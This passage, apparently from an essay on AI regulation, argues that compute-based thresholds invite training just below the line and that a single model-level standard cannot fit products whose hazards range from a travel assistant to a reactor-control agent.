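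10^25 × 10^(50/100) ≈ 3.2×10^25 FLOP,

which is not far below the example model's 3.6×10^25. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring registration and basic tests from models well below the line, but that would bring back a second tier.

A uniform standard for models also can't determine what evidence each product needs. Thousands of companies may build products on the same few models, and the hazards of those products range from a missed flight to a burst reactor. The travel assistant would never go on sale if every product had to meet the plant agent's standard, but if the travel assistant's standard applied to all of them, the plant owner could connect the agent to the reactor with almost no evidence that it was safe.
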